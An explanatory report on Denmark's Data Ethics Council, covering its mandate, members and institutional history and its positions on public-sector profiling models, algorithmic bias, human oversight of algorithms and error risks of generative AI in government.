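# Denmark's Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd): mandate, members, positions on AI and influence

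## What is the Data Ethics Council, and what is it allowed to do?

The Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd) is an independent advisory body that the Danish government set up in 2019. It advises the Folketing (the Danish parliament), ministers and public authorities on ethical questions about data and new technology, including artificial intelligence, and tries to get the public to discuss these questions. It publishes recommendations, comments on bills and advises officials who want its help. It has no decision-making power, so it cannot fine a company, stop an authority from using an algorithm or rule that somebody broke the law.

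### How the council came about

The idea for the council came out of business policy. On 12 March 2018 the government appointed a twelve-person expert group on data ethics, led by the digital entrepreneur Christiane Vejlø, to examine whether Danish companies could gain a competitive advantage from using data responsibly. Most members came from the private sector, according to the Danish Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' *The Danish Government appoints new expert group on data ethics* (2018). They included the head of the telecoms company TDC, a co-founder of the software firm Zendesk and an AI specialist from IBM. The group also had a few researchers.

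The expert group presented its draft recommendations on 13 September 2018 to the Disruption Council, the government forum that had decided to create the group. On 24 October, before the group had delivered its final report, the government announced that it would set up a data ethics council early in 2019. The emphasis had already shifted towards the public sector. Research Professional News quoted the innovation minister, Sophie Løhde, who wanted recommendations on using data "in a responsible and trustworthy way to develop the public sector".

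The Danish Expert Group on Data Ethics published its final report, *Data for the Benefit of the People*, in November 2018. The first of its nine recommendations was an independent council, which the group envisaged as fairly business-oriented. Members would act as ambassadors for data ethics in the business community, be responsible for an oath for directors and employees who work with data, maintain a toolbox for companies, help to develop a seal for ethical products and report to the government every year. The other eight recommendations covered the oath, the toolbox, the seal, a duty on the largest companies to report on their data ethics policies, public knowledge, Danish leadership abroad, support for new business models and ethical requirements in public procurement. The group acknowledged that it had worked only on business and thought that the public sector needed attention too.

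The government's mandate of 30 January 2019 combines the two strands. It keeps much of the business language, including the hope that companies will come to compete on responsible data use. But it drops the oath, makes the Danish Business Authority responsible for the toolbox with the council as an adviser, and gives public authorities as much weight as companies. The council also serves parliament, which the expert group had not proposed.

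The Danish government published its national AI strategy in March 2019, five months after the council was announced and several weeks after the council received its mandate. Some accounts nevertheless present the council as a product of the strategy. *Denmark*, a 2020 article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists it among the initiatives launched under the strategy. The two are loosely connected, as the January mandate already refers to the strategy and gives its ethical principles as one example of a subject on which the council can advise the authorities. The council had no members when the strategy came out; the first ten names are dated 3 April 2019.

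### What the mandate covers

The mandate defines data ethics as the ethical side of how technology relates to citizens' basic rights, legal protection and the fundamental values of society. This is wider than privacy and includes data that is not personal. The examples include bias in the training data of machine learning systems, addictive design, new uses of data in insurance, and robots in customer service. The government's definition sets out which questions data ethics covers without answering them, whereas the expert group had defined it more like a rule of conduct, as an active decision to make sure that nobody uses knowledge gained from data against the legitimate interests of a person or group.

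The council's work covers public debate about the dilemmas that new technology brings and support for the responsible and sustainable use of data in business and government. The OECD's policy database, in its entry *Danish Data Ethics Council* (2025), lists the council under AI governance bodies. This is reasonable given its current work, but in 2019 AI was one item in a list that also included business intelligence and big data.

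Within these tracks the council has five tasks:

- It advises the Folketing, ministers and public authorities on data ethics, and tells authorities about possible new measures in their own areas.
- It follows how society uses data and technology, and issues recommendations, reports and statements on general questions of principle.
- It informs the public and stirs up debate.
- It reports to the government once a year on its recommendations and activities.
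- It acts as a sparring partner for authorities, for instance on the AI strategy's ethical principles or the Business Authority's toolbox.

The fifth task is the least visible and may take up a good share of the effort. In 2024 the council sat in working groups on the EU's AI Act and on an advisory board for the police, and it advised the digital ministry on its strategy, as Nationalt Center for Etik's *Årsrapport 2024* records. (Nationalt Center for Etik, the National Centre for Ethics, is the public body that now houses the council.)

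The mandate requires the council to respect society's need to use data and to consider the many benefits data can bring when it gives advice. The council's job is therefore to find a balance, not only to issue warnings.

The council can take up any subject in this field on its own initiative or at the government's request. The Folketing has no right to make requests under the mandate, although it comes first among those the council is meant to advise.

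The right of initiative matters because the mandate does not require anyone to consult the council or answer it. In October 2023 Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen, a member of the Folketing, asked whether the climate and energy minister had sent a bill to the council for comment. Klima-, Energi- og Forsyningsministeriet (2023) replied that the council had not so far been on the responsible agency's consultation list. Two years later the ministry for the elderly left the council off the list for a bill on AI in elder care. The council noticed and responded anyway, in Dataetisk Råd's *Høringssvar til høring over udkast til lov om ændring af ældreloven* (2025).

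Even when ministries consult the council, it replies selectively. It received 29 consultation letters in 2022 and replied to five, according to Nationalt Center for Etik's *Årsrapport 2022*. In 2025 the council told the Folketing that it had not commented on the substance of a bill about PET, the security and intelligence service, because the deadline was too tight (Dataetisk Råd, 2025).

### Where its remit stops

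The council may not take a position, directly or indirectly, on an individual case or on whether someone has complied with the law. That work belongs to the supervisory authorities, above all Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection authority. Under the mandate, for example, the council should not respond to a pending Datatilsynet case by commenting on what counts as good data processing practice under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

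As an exception, the council may comment in general terms on the use of a particular technology even when that technology is involved in an ongoing case. For example, if Datatilsynet is examining one municipality's use of an algorithm, the council cannot discuss whether the municipality acted lawfully, but it can publish its view on whether municipalities should use such algorithms at all. Without this exception, anyone could silence the council on a controversial technology by filing a complaint about it.

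In *Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle*, a 2026 press release on algorithmic bias, the council argues that a lawful practice is not necessarily ethically defensible. It cites a tool for profiling the unemployed. The Board of Equal Treatment had ruled in 2022 that the tool did not unlawfully discriminate, and the council did not dispute the ruling.

The mandate also excludes legal problems in legislation, a limit that is harder to observe because the council comments on bills. The elder care bill, for example, would have let the minister make rules on how municipalities use health information and other confidential data to develop AI. The council found it troubling in principle that the Folketing should hand over such a broad power without parliamentary control, and recommended writing that control into the bill. It argued from privacy, self-determination and democratic legitimacy, which probably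 keeps the objection within the mandate, though only narrowly, since it could also be called a point of constitutional law.

The council also may not take a position on research projects that come before the research ethics committees, which approve health research in Denmark. Its work overlaps with that of the Danish Council of Ethics (Det Etiske Råd), which dates from 1987 and deals with biotechnology, genetic technology, the health service and medical research. The Data Ethics Council handles general ethical questions about data, but the Danish Council of Ethics can still take up similar questions when they concern, for example, research on health data. Under the mandate, the two councils are to cooperate and avoid duplicate work.

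In practice, the two councils' subjects overlap. The Danish Council of Ethics worked on AI in the health service in 2022, and the Data Ethics Council published a report on AI in health and welfare technology in 2025. The councils differ more clearly in their legal basis. An act of parliament sets the Danish Council of Ethics' mission, whereas the Data Ethics Council has only its mandate, a document of a few pages that the government rewrote after little more than a year.

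### Who appoints the members, and whom they have chosen

That rewriting, dated 9 March 2020, kept the definition, tasks and limits but enlarged the council from 12 members to 15 and changed who fills the seats.

| Who chooses | January 2019 | March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice minister, in consultation with the two other ministers (the chair) | 1 | 1 |
| Justice minister | 3 | 3 |
| Business minister | 3 | 3 |
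| Innovation minister (2019), finance minister (2020) | 3 | 3 |
| The Folketing's Legal Affairs Committee, by nomination | 2 | 3 |
| The three ministers jointly | none | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 15 |

Members serve for four years and can be reappointed once. The main criterion for choosing them must be practical or technical knowledge of how authorities and companies use technology, so that the council can give decision-makers concrete help. Research experience and an interest in law, philosophy or ethics also count, and ministers may appoint lay people, for example from civil society.

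Both versions state that the council is independent of the government. But a minister is involved in every appointment, because the justice minister formally appoints even the committee's nominees, after consulting the two other ministers. Until 2022, three ministries also supplied the secretariat. This does not prove that ministers steered the council's opinions, but the council's independence depends more on its members than on how they are appointed.

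The first chair was Johan Busse, citizens' adviser (borgerrådgiver) in the City of Copenhagen. Justitsministeriet's *Medlemmer af Dataetisk Råd* (2019), the justice ministry's list of the first members, shows which minister chose each one, and the choices closely match the ministers' portfolios. The business minister picked Vejlø and Mikkel Holm Sørensen, both from the 2018 expert group, and Jesper Bæk Overgaard, who ran data and analytics at TDC. The justice minister picked Jonas Christoffersen, director of the Danish Institute for Human Rights, and two professors, Mikkel Flyverbom of Copenhagen Business School and Janne Rothmar Herrmann of the University of Copenhagen. The innovation minister picked Rikke Hvilshøj of the association Dansk IT, Camilla Gregersen, who chaired the union Dansk Magisterforening, and Thomas Senderovitz, head of the Danish Medicines Agency. The committee had not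 yet filled its two seats.

Nobody on that list of ten worked in municipal management, although municipalities handle a large part of Danish welfare administration. The three ministers partly filled this gap with their joint appointments of Eik Møller, chief executive of the municipality of Ballerup, and Arne Grevsen, vice-chair of the trade union confederation Fagbevægelsens Hovedorganisation. Møller told DK Nyt, a news outlet for local government, that the need for good data ethics arises where solutions that help citizens intersect with those that only make staff more efficient, and that municipalities could contribute more on this.

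Nationalt Center for Etik's *Årsrapport 2025* reports that the council has 16 members including the chair, one more than the 2020 text provides for. Busse was still chair in September 2026. If the limit of two four-year terms applies as written, Busse and anyone else who has served since the start must leave in the spring of 2027.

### The move to the National Centre for Ethics

The National Centre for Ethics was established on 1 January 2022. According to its activity report for that year, its founders reasoned that new problems cut across the old divisions between bioethics, health ethics, data ethics and research ethics. The Data Ethics Council joined it that spring. A royal resolution of 11 May transferred responsibility for the council's secretariat from the finance, justice and business ministers to the health minister, with effect from 16 May. Statsministeriet's *Bekendtgørelse om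 ændring i forretningernes fordeling mellem ministrene* (2022), the order that put this into force, has a single provision, which covers only the secretariat and does not change the council's tasks or how its members are appointed.

The centre then merged the secretariats of the two ethics councils into one unit, Society and Ethics (Samfund og Etik), which should make duplicate work less likely. The merger also placed the Data Ethics Council, whose remit covers all of society, inside a health ministry, in a centre whose largest task is approving medical research.

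It is hard to tell how much the council itself costs. The centre had 51.3 full-time equivalent staff in 2025, up from 40.7 the year before, and operating costs of 50.8 million kroner, according to Nationalt Center for Etik. Those figures cover both councils and the national research ethics committees under one line of the state budget, so the council's own share must be much smaller. The council held six ordinary meetings in 2024 and four in 2025, plus seminars, while the Danish Council of Ethics met eleven times in each year. Its 2025 meetings and the work around them led to reports on generative AI, AI in health, age verification and facial recognition.

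The mandate's wording did not change after the move. In September 2026, Dataetisk Råd described its purpose and two tracks word for word as in January 2019. However, its administrative home is less settled. After a budget review of the health ministry's area, the centre that houses the council spent 2025 preparing to merge with the Danish Health Authority in 2026.

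## What has it said about profiling and algorithms that help make decisions?

A profiling model is a computer program that uses data about a person to estimate whether they have a trait that matters to an authority, such as a high risk of long-term unemployment. Developers increasingly train these models on cases the authority has already decided. The authority can decide a case based on the output alone, or a caseworker can consider the output alongside other information.

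### How Danish authorities use profiling models

Danish authorities were using such models before the council existed. *Når algoritmer sagsbehandler* (Akhtar, Thomsen and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Danish Institute for Human Rights, described several. Udbetaling Danmark, which pays out public benefits, set up a data unit in 2014 to look for payments that people were not entitled to. By 2019 it ran about 60 models. Most were simple search patterns staff had written by hand, but some of the newer ones used machine learning. A model typically checks the register data once a week and lists cases with a high statistical risk. Caseworkers see case numbers rather than names, and choose which cases to investigate.

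In 2017, the municipality of Gladsaxe began developing a model to find small children at risk of neglect or other serious problems. It chose 44 variables, including the parents' employment history and the child's use of dental care, but had only 117 past cases of vulnerable children aged six or under to train the model on. The municipality stopped after tests showed that the error rate would be too high. It had considered trying to improve the model with more intimate data from health visitors and its drug and alcohol centre.

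The national employment agency went further and used its model to predict which newly unemployed people would stay out of work for a long time.

The institute's own summary of the report, Institut for Menneskerettigheder's *Når algoritmer sagsbehandler* (2021), concluded that Denmark had no clear framework for these models. The law is technology-neutral, so the same rules apply whether a caseworker or a model assesses a citizen, and each authority had to work out for itself what the rules required of a model. Nor did anyone have an overview of how the public sector's use of AI affected human rights. The institute wanted the justice ministry to issue guidance that required an impact assessment before an authority decided to build a model, and again at intervals afterwards. Akhtar and colleagues also recommended a public register of every profiling model that authorities use on citizens. (The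 council has since proposed a register too, but for generative AI systems.)

The council does not appear to have published a separate opinion on profiling in welfare or employment services, although the ban on judging individual cases would not prevent one. It has commented briefly twice on the employment agency's model, which used information about whether a person was of "non-Western origin". In 2024 it worried that the model could stigmatise an already vulnerable group. The other comment was its 2026 remark about law and ethics. Readers have to piece together its views on welfare profiling from publications about other subjects.

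The overlap in people may be part of the reason. Frej Klem Thomsen, who co-wrote the institute's chapters on technology and discrimination, later managed the council's project on employee data, and another co-author, Rikke Frank Jørgensen, was in that project's reference group. The council may have seen little point in repeating the work, though that is a guess.

### The 2021 tool

Dataetisk Råd published *Dataetik* in October 2021, the same month as the institute's report. It is a practical guide for people who plan to use data, built around five steps and ten values: welfare, dignity, privacy, self-determination, equality, freedom, legal protection, transparency, security and accountability. The council defines a dilemma as a case where there are good reasons to use data but the use conflicts with one or more of these values. The Gladsaxe model is a good example of how the guide's questions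 work, although the council did not apply them to it.

Users first describe the project. They list the data, where the data come from, how long they will keep them, and whether the data are reliable and representative for the purpose. Then they state the intended result, including whether it will predict the traits or behaviour of particular groups and whether it will lead to an automatic decision about a citizen. Gladsaxe would have answered yes to prediction and no to automatic decisions, since caseworkers were to decide whether to look into each family the model picked out. Its 117 cases would already have seemed too few at this stage.

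Next, users set out the reasons for and against. In the reasons for, they explain who benefits, whether the technology can deliver the benefit, and whether they are using the data for something other than its original purpose. Gladsaxe, for example, would have used dental data for a new purpose. The questions about reasons against are more numerous and cover unfair discrimination, stigma, people's control over their own data, ways to correct errors and complain, and whether vulnerable citizens gain anything. Users must also consider whether they have done enough to avoid "unnecessary bias", and who is responsible for mistakes when an algorithm takes over from a caseworker.

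The third step is to weigh these reasons and ask whether less intrusive data could serve the same purpose. If not, the more numerous and serious the drawbacks are, the stronger the justification must be. The council suggests that public health normally weighs heavily and that economy and efficiency weigh less, though it adds that such generalisations are difficult. This is one of the few places where the council ranks anything, and the ranking would count against a model whose only benefit was cheaper casework.

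Users then decide whether to go ahead. If they are in doubt, they consider whether they would use the technology themselves, let their own child use it and publish their methods. If they go ahead despite known drawbacks, they should explain what they chose and what they rejected. Finally, they decide when to repeat the steps and who will make sure it happens.

No answer to these questions stops a project. Dataetisk Råd sets no threshold and says there is no formula for the weighing. Users do not have to show their answers to anybody, whereas the institute wanted authorities to publish at least extracts of their impact assessments. The tool also does not define how much bias is "unnecessary", which is probably the hardest question for anyone who builds a profiling model. In June 2026 the council launched an online tool for health and welfare staff, also meant to structure conversations about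 their own AI projects.

### Employee data, and the human in the loop

The council discussed bias, among many other topics, in a report for workplaces on employee data (Dataetisk Råd, 2024). The report opens with IDA Forsikring, an insurance company that introduced software to listen to customer service calls, score each employee and show the results on a big screen in the office. The company later removed the screen. The report covers how such data is collected and the systems that use it for hiring, dismissal, rewards and allocating work.

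The council gives five reasons to protect privacy at work: surveillance can humiliate people, stress them, deter them from acting freely, damage valuable relationships and leave them open to harmful uses of the data. It doubts that consent solves much, because an employee who fears consequences for saying no has not consented freely. It also warns of "gaming", where employees try to improve the measurement rather than achieve the goal. In one of its invented cases, a warehouse measures employees by the number of orders they pack. An employee who finds a mislabelled parcel scores better by sending the wrong item than by correcting the label.

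Dataetisk Råd wanted the report to clarify the problems so that managers, employees and politicians could discuss them properly. The report has no chapter of recommendations. It comes closest to practical advice in its discussion of the "human in the loop", the common idea that an algorithm is safe enough if a person makes the final decision.

The council accepts, as possible reasons for involving a person in the decision, that it makes it easier to hold somebody responsible and that people may feel more secure when a human being has decided their case. It is much more sceptical that the person and the system could reduce errors by catching each other's mistakes, because of how people behave.

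Human judgement is noisy, meaning that different people decide the same case differently, and the same person decides similar cases differently on different days. Dataetisk Råd cites a 2017 study of pre-trial detention in New York by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that an algorithm could reduce the number of people in detention by 42% without increasing crime or absconding, mainly because the judges reacted to details unrelated to risk. The figure is an estimate because nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released. Noise also makes oversight harder, because a caseworker who disagrees with the model has to work out which of them is wrong, and random errors have no pattern that would help.

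Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and to check a case faster and less thoroughly because a system has already processed it. It is well documented, especially in health care and among pilots. At worst, human approval becomes a formality, and the authority or company is in effect making fully automated decisions, only more slowly. In one of the council's cases, a municipality predicts which of its employees are at risk of stress. A manager notices that an employee seems to be under pressure but does nothing, because the system has rated the risk as low.

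Incentives can make this worse, because it is safer for a manager to overrule a good score than a bad one. If the manager hires an applicant whom the system ranked low and the applicant does badly, everyone can see the mistake, but if the manager rejects an applicant whom it ranked high, nobody finds out how that person would have done. The same may well hold in welfare, where a caseworker who ignores a warning about a child takes a visible risk. Akhtar and colleagues had already asked for official guidance on the danger that a model meant to support decisions ends up steering them.

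Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. People who have seen a system make a mistake may ignore it from then on, even when they know it is more accurate than they are.

Dataetisk Råd finds that changing the order of work does not avoid these problems. If caseworkers judge the case before they see the model's output, confirmation bias leads them to give the output weight when it agrees with them and discount it when it does not. If they see the output first, it acts as an anchor, pulling their judgement towards it more than it should and more than they realise.

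In an illustrative example (the numbers are not the council's), a caseworker alone gets 10 of 100 cases wrong, and a model gets 10 different cases wrong. If the caseworker always recognised the better answer when they disagreed, no errors would remain. If the caseworker rejected the model's answer in the 10 cases where only the model was right, and accepted it in the 10 where it was wrong, there would be 20 errors, twice as many as either would make alone. The council does not think this extreme is typical. It considers the effect on accuracy an empirical question, which an organisation can answer by measuring the error rates of people alone, the system alone and the two together.

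That seems right, but the test is harder to run than it sounds because it needs cases where somebody knows the correct answer. It is also worth running because the council's evidence comes largely from foreign courts, hospitals and aviation rather than from Danish caseworkers.

### Children and young people

The council was much more definite about children's lives online. In reply to a request from the Folketing's digitalisation committee during the 2023–24 session, it recommended a ban on unethical data collection and on the resale of data that can identify people, especially children and young people. It also said that privacy should be built into technology from the start. It wanted the law to forbid manipulation and features designed to keep children and young people on a platform, and it said apps should have such features switched off by default for everyone.

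The council argued that regulation is necessary because individuals cannot in practice stop digital services from harvesting their data. It did not mention public authorities' profiling of children, such as that in Gladsaxe. The closest it came was to criticise companies for aggressive commercial practices tailored to individual users.

### The 2026 explainer on algorithmic bias

On 11 September 2026 the council published *Hvad er algoritmisk bias?* ("What is algorithmic bias?"). It made the explainer with Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a professor at Aarhus University, and the university's centre for the experimental-philosophical study of discrimination, CEPDISC. The council names four ways bias can arise: through the use of data about groups, and through differences between groups in the assessments they receive, the accuracy of those assessments and the types of error.

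Deleting group data often does not stop an algorithm from treating groups differently, as the council explained in 2024. Suppose an employer used to underrate women, and that men more often list football on their CVs and women more often list yoga. An algorithm with no data on gender can still learn to prefer applicants who list football. The council points out that deleting the data can even do harm. If women have received lower grades than their abilities deserved, an algorithm needs data on applicants' gender to learn to correct for this.

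The other kinds of bias can conflict for purely arithmetical reasons. In this example, which is not the council's own, a model searches two groups of 1,000 people for those who need help.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who need help | 200 | 100 |
| People the model flags | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged people who do need help | 150 (75%) | 75 (75%) |
| Share of those in need whom the model finds | 75% | 75% |
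| People wrongly flagged | 50 of 800 (6.3%) | 25 of 900 (2.8%) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model finds the same share of those in need. But among people who need no help, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The developers could equalize these false alarm rates by lowering the threshold in group B until the model wrongly flags 56 of the 900 people there who need no help. Even if the model then also found all 100 people in need, only 100 of its 156 flags in group B, or 64%, would be correct, so a flag would be less reliable there than in group A.

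The general relation is:

wrong-flag rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

Here p is the share of the group that needs help, v is the share of flags that are correct, and s is the share of people in need whom the model finds. If v and s are the same for both groups but p differs, the wrong-flag rates must also differ, unless the model makes no errors. Dataetisk Råd recounts that two research teams proved results of this kind after a dispute over COMPAS, an American system for predicting whether offenders will commit new crimes. Replacing the model with a caseworker who judges people from the same data does not remove this constraint.

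Johan Busse, the council's chair, said at the launch that the important question is rarely whether an algorithm has bias, but which forms of bias society is willing to live with. According to the explainer, authorities and companies need to know which forms of bias they are choosing when they adopt a system.

The 2024 report is more useful for making the choice itself. Dataetisk Råd presents two accounts of when bias is wrong: when it creates or preserves unequal opportunities for a good life, and when it causes harm. Under either account, a system is compared with other ways of making the same decision, not with a perfect system. The harm account is probably easier to apply to welfare. If a flag leads to an offer of support, the worst error may be to overlook a child. If it leads to a fraud investigation, as it can at Udbetaling Danmark, a wrong flag does more harm to an innocent person,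 and the 6.3% in group A becomes the main concern. The council has not analysed a Danish welfare system in this way.

### Have authorities used any of this?

The 2021 tool went to the Folketing's business committee, and the employee data report went to its digitalisation committee. There is no documented case of a minister or an authority changing, dropping or approving a profiling model because of the tool, the report or the explainer.

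The closest thing to engagement is a pair of half-day conferences on algorithmic bias that the council arranged with CEPDISC and another research project, scheduled for 21 September 2026 in Copenhagen and the next day in Aarhus. Aarhus University's *Algorithmic Bias* listed talks by the police, the drug company Novo Nordisk and ATP, the pension institution that administers Udbetaling Danmark, on their practical experience. It also listed a Social Democratic and a Conservative politician. The police and ATP evidently had work on bias to present, but nothing in the programme indicates that they had used the council's publications in that work.

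## What does it ask of public authorities that use generative AI?

Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or video in response to an instruction. A single text generator can draft a letter, answer a question and summarise a case file, whereas a profiling model does one job, such as estimating a person's risk of unemployment. Danish authorities took up generative AI quickly. The online magazine Version2 surveyed all 98 municipalities in the summer of 2024, and the council read the answers as showing that 69 were working with generative AI, many only in trials.

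The council set out its position in *Generativ AI og offentlige myndigheder*, launched on 5 February 2025. It supports experiments, because authorities can only build skills and discover the technology's limits by working with it. But the council wants them to begin where mistakes do little harm, and to test more thoroughly as the potential harm increases.

### Why the council concentrated on errors

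The council lists 17 ethical problems with generative AI and narrows them to those an individual authority can do something about. It sets aside misuse, such as fraud, because it assumes authorities will not use the technology for that. It leaves most of the wider effects, such as energy use, copyright and lost jobs, to politicians. That leaves problems in ordinary use: errors, algorithmic bias, leaks of private data, unclear responsibility and systems that nobody can explain. The council focuses on errors as perhaps the most basic of these, because citizens need to be able to trust what authorities tell them and decide about them.

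The council also reviewed guidelines from six Danish and foreign bodies, including Datatilsynet and the municipalities' association KL. The guidelines often recommended human checks, but none addressed how many errors are acceptable or how an authority should measure them.

Because of this choice, the council says little about deepfakes, which show real people in invented situations. It notes that the victims of deepfake pornography are almost always women, and that such misuse is a reason to consider limiting which generative AI the public can use, or requiring labels and watermarks. It makes no recommendation on either.

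Language models make errors because they build an answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far, and a likely continuation can be false. A convincing answer with no basis in fact is called a hallucination. The council proofread the report with generative AI, and notes on the title page that the suggested corrections contained 19 errors.

### Six uses

What counts as an error depends on the task, so the council divides authorities' possible uses into six.

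| Use | Typical errors |
|---|---|
| Generating ideas | Unsuitable ideas |
| Editing text | Missed or newly introduced language mistakes, changes of meaning |
| Drafting text to the user's specification | Wrong facts, text that does not suit its purpose |
| Finding information | A wrong answer, or no answer although the system has the information |
| Summarising material | Invented facts, missing facts, misleading emphasis |
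| Assessing the facts of a case | An incorrect or imprecise assessment |

Using generative AI to suggest ideas or corrections raises fairly modest problems, since an employee can ignore bad ones. The system has more influence over the text when it writes drafts. When it is used to search for information, the risk depends largely on who is asking, because an authority can train its own staff to be critical of the answers but cannot assume that citizens know the risks.

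An authority can reduce the risk by giving a chatbot access to a database of its own rules and by lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. The chatbot then stays close to the wording of the authority's website, but its answers fit the individual question less well and can only be as correct and up to date as the website.

The council considered summaries the most ethically demanding of the uses it had found in Denmark. They often involve sensitive material, and an employee who relies on a summary may never notice what is missing. Using generative AI to assess the facts of a case is probably more controversial, because the assessment can decide what happens to a citizen. In early 2025 the council knew of no Danish authority that did this, although the US state of Nevada planned to use generative AI to help assess claims for unemployment benefit.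 The council therefore left the special problems of this use for later, so the report offers the least guidance on it even though errors there could do the most harm.

### The risk profile

An error rate alone does not show how serious a system's errors are. The council therefore asks authorities to assess a "risk profile for errors" for each use, made up of four parts:

- how often the system makes each kind of error
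- how likely people are to discover and correct the errors
- how much the remaining errors influence people's decisions
- which decisions they influence, and what follows for citizens and staff

Suppose two systems each produce 10,000 answers a month, 3% of the answers are wrong, and half of the errors that go unnoticed affect what someone does (the numbers are invented). The first system helps caseworkers, who catch 200 of the 300 errors, so 50 errors have consequences. The second answers citizens directly, and they notice only 30 errors, so 135 have consequences, although the two systems are equally accurate. The fourth part can still reverse the order. If the citizens' chatbot only gives opening hours, while the caseworkers' system helps them decide who is entitled to support, the 50 errors may well be worse than the 135.

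The council gives no formula for combining the four parts. That is reasonable, because a wasted trip to the town hall and a wrongly refused benefit cannot be measured in the same unit. But two authorities could assess the same system in good faith and reach different profiles.

### How many errors are too many?

Dataetisk Råd discusses three possible standards. An example, again with invented numbers, makes them easier to compare. A municipality wants a chatbot to answer citizens' questions. Its staff now answer 4% of questions incorrectly, and the chatbot would answer 3% incorrectly. The municipality could also build a better search page, where 1% of answers would be wrong.

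Under a **fixed threshold**, a system makes too many errors if its error rate is above a set figure. The strictest version allows no errors, on the grounds that an authority must not knowingly make mistakes. The council first objects that this is a double standard, since people make mistakes too and nobody closes a municipality because of it. A looser threshold, such as 0.1%, or different thresholds for different uses would partly meet that objection. But a threshold can still rule out an improvement. The chatbot's error rate is far above 0.1%, and if the threshold applies only to generative AI, the municipality may keep relying on its staff and make 100 more errors than it would with the chatbot. If the threshold applies to everything, the staff and the search page fail as well.

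The chatbot meets the standard of being **no worse than current practice**, because its 3% error rate is below the current 4%. The council raises three objections to this standard. First, it leaves out the search page, which would be better than both the chatbot and current practice. Second, it makes generative AI easier to introduce the worse an authority already does its job, so an authority with a 10% error rate could justify a chatbot with a 9% rate. Third, it considers only errors. If the staff erred in 2% of cases, the chatbot would fail the standard even if it gave many more citizens quick answers at any time of day.

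**No better alternative overall.** The third standard compares all the advantages and drawbacks of every option. The chatbot makes 200 more errors per 10,000 questions than the search page, but it could still be the best choice if it helped people who cannot find their way around a search page and that benefit outweighed the extra errors. The council objects on practical grounds that a small municipality may not have the time or skill for such a broad comparison, and that a simpler rule might be good enough.

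The council's position is closest to the third standard. It wants authorities to compare a system's risk profile with the risks of the relevant alternatives. These always include current practice and other ways of designing the system or fitting it into the work. But improving on current practice does not justify a system if that practice is worse than society would or should accept. In that case, the authority must also look at other ways of improving its work.

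In the example, if 4% is an unacceptable error rate, the municipality cannot defend the chatbot merely by pointing out that 3% is lower, and has to consider the search page. If 4% is acceptable, the answer is less clear, because the council does not say how hard an authority must look for alternatives without generative AI. It also does not say who decides what society should accept, or how far better service can make up for more errors. The council rejects the arguments that a system must be perfect and that any improvement on today is enough, but it leaves most of the difficult cases in between to judgement.

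### Why errors are hard to count

An authority can apply these three standards only if it knows the error rate. For older kinds of AI, the error rate is often fairly simple to measure. Developers can test a spam filter, for example, by running it on 10,000 emails that people have already sorted and counting how many it sorts differently.

A chatbot is harder to test because it does many jobs at once. It may be good at parking rules and bad at explaining how to request access to documents, so the authority has to test each subject. Many different wordings can also be right, so there is no single correct text to compare an answer with. And people may disagree about what is good, for example whether a summary should use words that everyone understands or precise technical terms.

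Standard tests measure only part of what an authority needs to know. BERTScore, for instance, compares the language of a summary with that of the original, which can reveal material that does not belong in the summary but not important omissions. The council also looked at how well language models find hallucinations in other models' text, and the best ones in 2024 found about three out of four.

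The report's other scores are also from 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, the best models answered 86–89% of questions correctly, against about 90% for human experts in their own fields. On TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, they scored 80–82%, against 94% for people. In a standard test of summarization, the best models made errors in about 1–4% of summaries. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these scores don't indicate a new system's error rate. The council's point about testing still holds, because a municipality can't infer from even an excellent general score how often a chatbot will misstate its local rules.

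The council therefore regards human assessment as the best available method. People can score a large sample of answers, compare them in pairs with answers employees wrote, or deliberately try to make the system fail (red teaming). Comparison in pairs shows only which answer is better, not how many errors the system makes. Because assessors often disagree, an authority may need several for each answer.

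A rough calculation, which is not the council's, shows how much work this can take. If assessors check 1,000 of the chatbot's answers and find 30 errors, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 4%, so the municipality could not be sure that the chatbot was better than its staff. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 3% and 4%, it would need to check about 5,300 answers from the chatbot and another 5,300 from staff. To be reasonably confident that a system's error rate is below a threshold of 0.1%, it would need to check about 3,000 answers and find no errors. The municipality may have to repeat the checks whenever it changes the underlying model.

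The council thinks testing should increase with the risk, although it admits that this takes difficult judgements. It also considered two alternatives. One is that authorities should not use generative AI at all, because existing testing methods are too imprecise. But anyone who holds this view has to say how much precision would be enough, and a ban seems excessive for a tool that corrects spelling. The other is that every system should go through the same tests, which makes results easy to compare but demands too much of harmless systems and too little of dangerous ones.

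The error rate is part of the risk profile, but nobody knows it before the test, so the council bases the amount of testing on the other three parts, which an authority can estimate beforehand. The authority should test more when people catch fewer of the errors, when the errors influence decisions more, and when the decisions matter more.

### The limits of human checks

Many guidelines rely on an employee to check what the system has written. The council doubts this safeguard for reasons similar to those it gave about human oversight of decision algorithms, including automation bias. With generative AI, checking can also use up most of the time saved, since an employee normally has to read a 200-page case file to check a summary of it properly. Some errors can't be seen in a single text. For example, somebody has to compare many letters to discover that a system writes more coldly to one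 group than to another. When a chatbot answers citizens directly, no employee sees the answer before they do.

The council accepts human checks, but it asks authorities not to assume that these checks work. Staff need time and training to carry them out, and citizens should know whether anybody has checked what they read.

### The eight recommendations

The first six are for authorities:

1. Begin with uses that have a low risk profile, and involve citizens, staff and other affected parties in developing and evaluating the system.
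2. Distinguish between systems with high and low risk profiles, and use generative AI only with sufficient measures in place to limit the risk of errors.
3. Assess the whole risk profile systematically for each use.
4. Test the quality of a system more extensively the higher the rest of its risk profile is.
5. Explain how employees check the system's output, and give those employees the resources they need.
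6. Before using a system, set up ways to identify, document, disclose and correct errors.

The last two are for the government:

7. Develop common guidelines on how authorities must handle the risk of errors.
8. Create a national public register of the generative AI systems that authorities use.

The sixth recommendation is the most concrete of those for authorities. Its measures can include a way for citizens to complain, stored copies of the text the system generated, and procedures for compensating people harmed by errors.

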